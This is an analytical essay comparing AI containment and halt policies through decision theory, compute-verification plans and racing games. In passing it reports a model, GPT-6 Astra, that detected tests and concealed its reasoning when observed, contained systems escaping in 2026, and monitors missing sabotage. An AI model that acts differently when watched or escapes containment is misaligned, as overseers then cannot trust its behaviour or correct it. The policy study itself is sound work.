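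Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a version limited to catastrophes, arguing that when catastrophic outcomes are possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst cases. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie in the distant future. And regulators may face uncertainty, with no probabilities to work from.

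The first two grounds are reasons to think that governments will do too little even when judged by expected value. Both apply to AI, because a company or government that slows down immediately loses money or a lead, while nobody will ever see the catastrophe it may have prevented. Only the third ground could justify maximin.

The precautionary principle doesn't specify how much precaution is enough. In his 2024 essay, Sunstein suggests that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and avoiding that worst case does not itself cause very large losses. *There is no core to precaution* questions whether any single rule can capture what cautious people do, and instead examines various precautionary practices in navigation.

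### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational, since someone who followed it consistently could never cross a street. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Because the worst outcome of taking that job is death, maximin requires turning it down, however good the job and however safe the plane.

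Harsanyi's basic objection is that maximin lets a very unlikely event determine the whole decision. He accepts that the rule sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argues that it does so only when maximising expected value would lead to much the same choice.

Sunstein partly answers Harsanyi's objection. Rawls recommended maximin only for cases where people don't know the probabilities, and we know that planes rarely crash, so the New Yorker's choice isn't such a case. This reply works when the probabilities are entirely unknown, but Sunstein admits that this is rare. If regulators know that a catastrophe has a probability between 0.02% and 0.05%, Harsanyi's objection still applies, even though they don't know where in that range the probability lies.

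Harsanyi's objection to maximin is weaker against AI precautions than against refusing to fly, because few people who worry about AI think an AI catastrophe is as unlikely as a plane crash. But if the probability is as high as 10%, the models of Bostrom and Jones suggest that expected value already favours a great deal of caution, so maximin is hardly needed.

Sunstein adds a practical difficulty. Suppose a society faces 20 dangers, each with a catastrophic worst case of unknown probability. If it spends all it can on eliminating the first, it will have nothing left for the other 19, or for lesser harms that are almost certain to happen.

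### Three policies in three possible worlds

A small example shows how much depends on each policy's worst case. Suppose alignment is either easy, hard but solvable with more time, or impossible to solve before developers can build a system they cannot control. The invented scores below run from 0, a worst-case outcome such as extinction, to 100, safe superintelligence without delay.

| Policy | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Alignment is unsolvable in time |
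|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Containment | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| Halt | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Unrestricted development gives the best result if alignment is easy and ends in catastrophe otherwise. Containment delays the benefits but gives researchers time to solve alignment if it is hard. If they don't solve it, the restrictions stay in place and people live with useful but limited systems. Under a halt, people keep roughly the AI of 2026 in every case.

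Expected value requires probabilities, so suppose for now that the three cases are equally likely. Minimax regret, a third rule, compares each policy with the best one for the case that turns out to be true. If alignment is easy, for example, a halt scores 20 and the best policy scores 100, so the halt's regret is 80. Someone using this rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Worst score | Expected score | Largest regret |
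|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted development | 0 | 33 | 60 |
| Containment | 30 | 57 | 20 |
| Halt | 20 | 20 | 80 |

All three rules select containment. Expected value would select unrestricted development if the chance that alignment is easy were above about 69% and the other two cases were equally likely. The maximin and minimax regret results don't depend on the probabilities.

If contained systems can still escape, containment instead scores 0 when alignment is unsolvable in time. Its worst case is then as bad as that of unrestricted development, and maximin selects the halt. The escapes of 2026 make this assumption hard to dismiss. A score of 10 would put containment ahead of unrestricted development but still behind a halt, which guarantees 20 points. Containment can win under maximin just by having a better worst case than unrestricted development only if a halt is impossible.

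The other two rules still select containment after this change, with an expected score of 47 and a largest regret of 20, because extinction scores only 20 points below a halt. Someone who cares about future generations would score extinction much lower. If every catastrophe scores −100 instead of 0, containment has an expected score of 13 and a largest regret of 120, and all three rules select the halt. Maximin requires only a ranking of the worst outcomes, while the other two rules also depend on how far apart the outcomes are.

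A halt might also end in catastrophe, for instance if one government broke it in secret and lost control of what it built. If that could happen in the case where alignment cannot be solved in time, all three policies have the same worst score and maximin ranks them equally. One way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst scores, as Rawls did when comparing societies. Containment then ranks first, with 60 against the halt's 20. Sunstein suggests that when two options have similar downsides, it can make sense to choose the one with the better upside. Applied mechanically, this would select unrestricted development, which is a poor choice here because it ends in catastrophe in two of the three cases, while each of the other policies does so in only one.

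Harsanyi's objection is strongest when every policy could end in disaster. Maximin treats a halt that has one chance in 1,000 of collapsing into catastrophe the same as containment that has one chance in three of failing. To choose between them, people have to estimate how likely each disaster is, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The value of keeping an option open

Another argument for caution does not require pessimism. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, examined irreversible decisions, such as developing a wilderness. They found that if better information will arrive later, even someone who maximises expected value should be more reluctant to take an irreversible step now, because waiting keeps both choices open.

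The scores above can illustrate this. Suppose that a system built today has a 60% chance of being safe, worth 100, and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, worth 0. Building it now has an expected score of 60. Waiting costs 5 points, so a safe system built later is worth 95. If researchers find out during the wait whether the system is safe, people can build it only if it is, and otherwise settle for the 20 points of a halt:

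0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 20 = 65.

The gain from waiting comes entirely from what they learn. If they learn nothing while waiting and build the system anyway, the expected score is 0.6 × 95 = 57, which is worse than building it immediately.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) bases a second principle on this reasoning. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is, they should spend money to keep the option of preventing it later. Containment can be seen as an application of this principle, since developers accept some expense and delay to keep the ability to stop.

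A halt preserves that ability more securely, but containment lets researchers study stronger models, at the risk of an escape. In the example, if an escape during the study would be a catastrophe, studying the system under containment beats building it at once only if the chance of escape is below about 8%, because 65 × 0.92 is roughly 60.

Waiting also has irreversible effects, since nobody can bring back the people who die before a cure arrives. The argument therefore supports whichever policy leaves more room to correct a mistake, which isn't always delay, though extinction would leave no room for correction.

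### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case every sector using it suffers damage and some cannot switch back. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable by then.

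If the technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1) × Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

Qₙ and Qₒ are the productivity of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates, so the left side is what the sector gains immediately by switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss if the disaster arrives and the sector cannot switch back, which is the output the old technology would have produced plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output. Here δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

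Sectors with a low δ meet the condition first. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors can meet it. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20%, twice a survey estimate of the existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so after 20 years without one, μ has fallen to about 8%.

In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The condition then gives the following dates.

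| Yearly growth of the new technology | Least dangerous sector switches | Most dangerous sector switches |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | After 18 years | After 43 years |
| 3.8% | After 9 years | After 59 years |

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth leads the safest sectors to adopt sooner but delays full adoption by 16 years. They reason that a technology that improves faster can also do more damage if it goes wrong, and that when future benefits are growing quickly, a short delay takes away only a small part of their total value.

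The long initial waits depend partly on the assumption that the two technologies start out equally productive, so nobody gains by switching right away. If the new one were already 25% more productive, the least dangerous sector should adopt it immediately, even with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome with a regulatory sandbox, which lets sectors with limited potential for harm use the technology freely and bars the others until a set date.

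This supports the part of containment that limits where people may use AI. It is much less useful for deciding how fast companies should develop AI, because in the model the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. Only sectors that have adopted the technology can suffer damage, so the model can't represent an attack before release, like the one on Hugging Face. The model also measures harm in lost output, so it is poorly suited to assessing extinction.

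### Does learning require use?

The case for gradual adoption also assumes that people learn about the danger simply as time passes, at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also acknowledge that early use might teach people more, or might increase the risk.

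Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and examines the alternative, in which people discover harms only by using AI. Suppose that a year of full use brings a benefit of 1, that harmful AI also does damage of 3, and that the probability of harm is μ. Without any learning, AI is worth using only if 1 − 3μ is positive, so at any μ below 33%. Now suppose that one year of full use reveals the truth and that people can then stop. Over two years, ignoring discounting, they can expect

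(1 − 3μ) + (1 − μ) = 2 − 4μ,

because they continue in the second year only if AI proves harmless. The trial is worthwhile at any μ below 50%. In this case the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt AI sooner.

The result changes when adoption cannot be reversed. Under either assumption about learning, someone who expects AI to do more good than harm should then adopt it more slowly than if there were nothing to learn. If people learn only by using AI, a pessimist may still have reason to try a little, since good news could justify using more.

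Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can notice and respond to. His argument is convincing for these harms, and it counts against long delays before release, because laboratory tests can miss how people will change their behaviour once a product is in general use. The argument doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

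Safety research on frontier models falls somewhere between the two assumptions. Researchers can learn a good deal without releasing a model, but they have to build and run it, which is already risky. A model that recognises tests may also behave well until release, in which case several years without incident in the laboratory would lower μ by much less than the formula assumes.

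## The case for halting instead

Advocates of a halt expect containment to fail at the moment when failure is permanent. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody knows how to align a system much more capable than its makers.
2. If such a system escaped human control, people might never regain it.
3. Containment gives no reliable warning before that happens.
4. Every advance under containment brings developers closer to building such a system.
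5. All developers should therefore stop before they build one, until somebody knows how to do it safely.

The claim about alignment comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain that developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Companies also haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping models from lying to users or preventing people from tricking them into giving forbidden answers.

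Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. The case for a halt doesn't require that much certainty. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction is already unacceptable, since societies take strict precautions against much smaller and less likely disasters, for example in the nuclear industry. They single out loss of control because people could probably survive a war or an engineered pandemic, but not a hostile system that had permanently disempowered them.

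Much of the argument about warnings comes from the AI Futures Project, whose researchers doubt that anyone can tell how dangerous a model is. The tests of GPT-6 Astra support that doubt. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Containment did produce warnings in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. But people can learn from such a failure only if they notice and survive it, and a more capable system might not fail in small ways first.

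Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. The comparison illustrates the last premise, because a driver who slows down is still approaching the edge. The premise is true but incomplete, because researchers also learn from each advance. It supports a halt only if the danger grows faster than their knowledge, and nobody has measured how fast either grows.

In his essay on restraining AI development, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, says he thinks opponents of restraint often avoid its basic logic. If humanity can survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down substantially, then someone who rejects any such slowdown has in effect decided that in those scenarios "our plan is to die". This concession carries some weight because his employer would lose a great deal under a halt. However, he does not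 favour an indefinite halt, and he raises several of the most serious objections to one.

### Four proposals

The best-known proposals differ greatly in what they would stop and in how detailed they are. The 2023 open letter and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence were short public appeals, while Scher and colleagues drafted a full international agreement. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which governments follow its "Plan A" and delay superintelligence until 2040.

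| Proposal | What would stop | How long | What would end it | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the period | No method set out |
| Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed time | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe, and strong public support | No method set out |
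| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | Proven alignment methods and strong controls on misuse | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews with researchers |
| Plan A | Rapid self-improvement, and later all progress beyond the level of top human experts | Until about 2040 | Great confidence that AI is aligned | Chip tracking, mutual audits, publication of research |

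The 2023 letter was the weakest of these. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that when people worried about AI held a debate on pausing that year, nobody could be found to argue for the letter's version. Most people thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might have stopped nothing. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell argued that the letter neglected existing misuse of AI in favour of hypothetical threats.

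The 2025 statement improves on the letter by making the halt depend on evidence instead of a date. But a regulator could not enforce it as written, because it gives no way to tell which training run would lead to superintelligence.

MIRI's draft answers this with computing thresholds. It counts the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
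- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², they may train freely.

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the upper limit. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a limit that is too high could be disastrous.

Plan A combines pacing, containment and a halt. The United States and China would set a common ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems about as able as the most brilliant people, then use those systems to solve alignment. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that it depends mainly on keeping these systems in guarded data centres. Connections to the outside would be so slow that copying out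 a model's weights would take decades. He says this would not work for a superintelligence. After the escapes of 2026, assuming that it would contain even weaker systems is demanding.

The AI Futures Project does not want to wait for a treaty before stopping AI research. Lifland says the best course is to pause as soon as possible and then negotiate either Plan A or "Plan S" (he links to MIRI's draft for the latter). If China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the plan's authors said Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

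### What people could still use

All four proposals target more capable AI, so people could keep using most of what they already have. MIRI's draft would let companies run existing models and develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. A Semafor columnist agrees with 80,000 Hours that current models still have a great deal to offer, but adds that the full benefits depend on more data centres.

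Plan A would give up even less. Alexander describes a world in which AI takes over most office work in the 2030s, cures various diseases and makes the economy grow by more than 10% a year, sometimes by more than 100%. But he calls this part of the plan a "pleasant fantasy", so it is poor evidence of what a slowdown would be like.

The main loss under a halt is the benefits that only stronger models could provide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, and the risk that inspections would leak secrets.

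A halt also becomes more burdensome the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. OpenAI has already rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so a halt that began now might have to restrict who can run some existing models.

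### How inspectors would check a halt

Verification plans focus on chips because chips are much easier to count than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power is measurable and that few companies have enough of it for frontier work. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would use technical controls, chip tracing and regulation to prevent dangerous training runs. MIRI's draft and Plan A would both proceed roughly as follows.

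1. Governments take control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design advanced AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors at the factories can check where every chip goes.
2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide. Sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers help to find the rest. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of them.
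3. They bring the chips under monitoring. MIRI's draft forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites.
4. They check what the chips are doing. Running a finished model usually requires much less communication between chips than training a large one. *Article VII* of a draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website therefore allows inspectors to limit how fast chips exchange data. If inspectors cannot establish what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off.
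5. They check the training and research that remain legal. Medium-sized training runs may use only approved methods, and a new algorithm in one of them would be evidence of forbidden research. Inspectors also interview researchers, of whom perhaps only tens of thousands have the necessary skills.

If a country breaks the agreement, the others begin with diplomacy and sanctions. MIRI's draft also lets them use other means to disrupt that country's project. Carlsmith thinks cyberattacks or military strikes might be needed as a last resort, and warns that they could start a war between great powers.

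The equipment would be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre. But the technology isn't ready, and Alexander expects it to take one to two years.

A rough calculation shows why the limit of 16 chips makes sense. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴. Someone with a small private cluster could therefore train a modest model without permission, but could not quickly exceed the main limit.

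The chips that inspectors fail to find are a bigger problem. Suppose the world has 20 million chips of this kind and a government hides 1.5% of them, or 300,000. If it could link them all, they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about an hour. Hidden chips are less of a problem under Plan A than under MIRI's draft, because a hidden project would struggle to keep up with legal projects that are still advancing. Under a complete halt, it would only have to pass the level that legal projects had reached when they stopped.

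Better algorithms would help the hidden project. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A developer with a share s of a paused leader's computing power would then catch up after

8 × log₂(1/s) months.

That is a little over two years with 10% of the leader's computing power, four years with 1.5%, and about four and a half years with 1%. The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden project with 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two figures measure different things, and Carlsmith himself expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a halt, when researchers have less computing power for experiments. Even so, the difference between four years and more than ten shows how uncertain the safe length of a halt is.

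This is also why MIRI would ban some research. At the same rate of progress, in four and a half years an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could do as much as a run of 10²⁴ does today. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind current language models, cut the required computing power by a factor of 7.2.

Reliable inspections could change what governments want to do, as well as what they can do undetected. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the risk of extinction is 50% if one country rushes to superintelligence, 60% if its rival gets there first, and 10% if both wait. Suppose the country values a future it leads at 100, one its rival leads at 50, a shared one at 75, and extinction at 0. Rushing while the rival waits is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, but waiting together is worth 0.9 × 75 = 67.5. Letting the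 rival rush alone is worth only 0.4 × 50 = 20. The country should therefore wait if it can see that its rival is waiting. Carlsmith acknowledges that this doesn't help with a government that thinks the danger is imaginary.

### A jump when the halt ends

Critics of a halt fear that progress would build up during it and arrive all at once afterwards. Suppose that each year the computing power available for one training run doubles, and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. After ten years, a developer could carry out a run about 60 million times (2¹⁰ × 3¹⁰) as effective as one at the start. With a jump that large, people could not find the faults in simpler systems first, as they can when progress is gradual.

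MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent most of the improvement in algorithms, which accounts for a factor of about 59,000 in this example. Its draft would let factories keep making chips, so a thousandfold increase in computing power would remain. If governments then raised the training limit tenfold each year, developers would need three years to use the extra chips, and researchers could examine each new generation of models. Governments could also restrict chip production. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* thought heavy limits on supply could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if algorithms kept improving slowly.

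The objection is therefore weak if the halt ends in an orderly way, but much stronger if the agreement collapses, because nobody could then enforce a gradual increase.

### Safety research without stronger models

A halt would prevent researchers from building the stronger models that some safety research needs, but Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If he is right, researchers could make good use of at least a few years without anything stronger.

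It is less clear what advocates of a halt would do with several decades. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people are intelligent enough to solve alignment, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave the problem to the enhanced researchers. Carlsmith expects most forms of enhancement to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the work. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one author also asked what would happen if the enhanced people raced to superintelligence faster.

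Carlsmith would rather have AI systems do most of the alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. Plan A depends on a level in between, at which AI is good enough to solve alignment and people can still contain it. Nobody has shown that such a level exists. If it does not, Carlsmith's approach fails along with Plan A, and the argument for Yudkowsky and Soares's long halt becomes much stronger.

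### A halt that never ends

A halt could become permanent if its conditions were too strict. Under MIRI's draft, governments might require a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work for superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. They might also want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. With so many conditions, somebody could always find a reason to continue the halt.

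Carlsmith objects to advocates who demand something like a formal proof of safety, because waiting is also dangerous. He assumes that other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year. Over 50 years, the risk is about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If superintelligence would remove those threats, a 50-year halt would have to lower the risk from AI by about five percentage points to be worthwhile, even for someone who cares mainly about future generations. The required reduction is smaller if superintelligence would leave some of these threats in place or create new ones, which Carlsmith thinks is plausible.

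He nevertheless expects the first years of a halt to pass this test easily, because researchers could solve the simplest problems first. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer in case alignment turns out to be very hard. Governments could end it early. This approach is sensible given the uncertainty, as long as the agreement includes a workable procedure for doing so.

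A procedure for restarting development is hard to design because somebody has to decide that a more capable system would be safe, and the AI Futures Project says nobody can currently make that judgement. A halt gives people time to learn how to make it, but they still have to make it eventually.

International distrust adds another difficulty. Carlsmith points out that a country applying to resume development would have to show an international body how its system works. If the body's staff included people from a rival country, the rival might learn the system's secrets and use them in a hidden project. Plan A would leave fewer secrets to steal by requiring companies to publish their research. But the leading country would then have to give up its advantage in algorithms, and Carlsmith doubts that its security officials would agree.

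### Restarting on worse terms

A halt could also end too soon. Alexander cites arms-control treaties as a warning. The START agreements limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last of them in 2023, and it expired in 2026. By his account, the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI agreement collapsed similarly, the race would resume, possibly with more chips, more competitors close to the frontier and less trust between governments.

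The AI Futures Project designed Plan A around the risk that the agreement will collapse. The plan is meant to finish the necessary safety work within a decade or two, before the agreement is likely to fail, and to make a collapse less dangerous. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, rivals could destroy the computing power a country had built under the agreement, for instance with kill switches. A country that broke the agreement would then lose much of what it hoped to gain.

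MIRI's researchers considered getting rid of existing chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI, but the chips that run today's models could also be used to restart the race quickly.

A halt that collapses may still have been worthwhile, because researchers would keep what they had learned, and Carlsmith thinks the early years are the most valuable for alignment research. But the halt would have done harm if the participants had learned little and then resumed development in a greater hurry. A halt is therefore a much better policy if governments decide in advance what research it is for and fund it from the start.

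### Enforcement and the concentration of power

Carlsmith's greatest worry about international restraint is that it could concentrate power. A body strong enough to stop every AI project in the world could abuse that power, especially if one country or coalition enforced the rules through military superiority. He is less worried about ordinary national regulation, since a government can regulate AI without developing it, just as it can approve aircraft without building them.

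Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, since perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history if a company built an aligned superintelligence. Rodriguez and Cox add that Plan A would not create a single global regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results.

Controls on chips would not affect most people much. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent. Restrictions on research would be more intrusive, because a researcher can work out an algorithm without specialised equipment that an inspector could find. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research would quickly become "extremely scary".

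Advocates of a slowdown disagree about whether to restrict the sharing of algorithms. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a critic called for penalties for researchers who share new algorithms, arguing that limits on data centres alone won't prevent extinction. A co-author of the paper replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge the dangers of AI, but he was open to them if governments could reduce the drawbacks.

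How much surveillance a halt needs depends largely on how long it has to last. Carlsmith thinks controlling chips would be enough for a large coalition to be reasonably confident that nobody would build a catastrophic system for at least a few years. A halt of several decades would probably need close supervision of research as well, because better algorithms would eventually make small, hidden clusters dangerous. The objection about power is therefore much stronger against MIRI's proposal than against a halt of two or three years.

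### Where the two sides agree

Carlsmith takes a position between the two camps. He doubts that a single long pause would solve the problem permanently. He would apply restrictions at every new level of capability, with realistic standards for moving on and the ability to stop if nobody can meet them. He calls this "building the brakes". He also rejects the view that safety researchers should give up technical work and campaign only for a ban.

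Both camps could accept a halt that begins when safeguards fail. If a model escaped the strictest available isolation, or monitors repeatedly missed sabotage, there would be serious doubt that restrictions can prevent a catastrophe, and advocates of containment would have little reason to continue. Amodei already says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he also wants a regulator with the power to ban a model that proves too dangerous. Lifland and his colleagues support letting the government block training and internal use as well as releases, although they expect bitter arguments over individual decisions.

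They would still disagree about what should trigger a halt. An advocate of containment wants evidence of failure before stopping, while MIRI's researchers want to stop before anyone trains a system whose failure could be irreversible. A conditional halt is safe only if a recognisable failure comes before an irreversible one, and MIRI's researchers doubt that it would. Governments could reduce this disagreement by setting the trigger low, for example at the first escape from the strictest isolation, even if the escape did no damage.

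Any such halt would also need preparation. Fist and colleagues want the government to develop verification technology now and to decide in advance what level of automated AI research is too dangerous. MIRI's researchers would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to the full agreement. If the technology takes one to two years to develop, as Alexander expects, and the safeguards fail before it is ready, governments will have to order a halt they cannot verify.

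## Whether restraint survives competition between companies and states

A company that slows down may lose customers, researchers and investors to one that doesn't. Containment creates this problem because it adds expense and delay. A halt makes it worse because developers give up more and anyone who cheats has more to gain. Governments face the same problem with their rivals.

Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, expects companies that hold back to lose more ground to competitors as AI does more of the research. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor had automated its research and worked four times as fast, the same pause would put OpenAI four months behind. Agreements to slow down may therefore be easier to reach now than later.

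### Two companies, two games

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. If they make the same choice, they share the market and each earns 50. If only one races, it earns 80 and the other earns 10. Racing also endangers everyone, with a 10% chance of catastrophe if one company races and 20% if both do. After a catastrophe, neither company earns anything, so a company that races alone can expect to earn 0.9 × 80 = 72. The table gives A's expected earnings, then B's.

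| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 50, 50 | 9, 72 |
| A races | 72, 9 | 40, 40 |

A earns more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and expect 40 each, although they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

Now suppose the people in charge think a catastrophe is far worse than earning nothing and value it at −250. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 250 = 47.

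| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 50, 50 | −16, 47 |
| A races | 47, −16 | −10, −10 |

Each company now does best by matching the other's choice to restrain itself or race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Mutual restraint is stable once both companies expect it, but so is a race. With these numbers, A should restrain itself only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will do the same.

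If both companies value a catastrophe below −220, the first game becomes the second. If they value it below −310, each would restrain itself even if the other raced.

A penalty can have the same effect on companies that care only about profit. With an expected fine of 25 for racing, a company in the first game gets 47 if it races alone and 15 if both race, so each company again does best by copying the other. An expected fine above 31 makes restraint the best choice whatever the other company does. If regulators catch only half of all violations, the actual fine has to be twice the expected fine.

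Verification helps in the assurance game by making A more confident about B. It can also help in the prisoner's dilemma if the companies face the same choice with each new generation of models. A company that cheats gains 22 once, but its competitor then races too, and the cheater loses 10 in every later generation, so cheating is worthwhile only if fewer than three generations remain. If the cheating takes two generations to discover, the gain is 44, and cheating is worthwhile with as many as four generations left. Verification alone is therefore weakest near the end of a race, when the models are most dangerous.

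The heads of two leading companies have described their situation as an assurance game. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these answers. They are weak evidence of what either man would do, because neither risks anything by favouring a pause that nobody expects.

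### More rivals, more enmity, more information

An older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models how competition can lead developers to neglect safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
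3. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, because precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a loss. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

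s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know about capabilities | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
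| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely here. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a competitor is close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper, qualifies this result by pointing out that teams may also learn that they are far apart, in which case they compete less. The leading American companies are close together, so the harmful effect is more likely for them.

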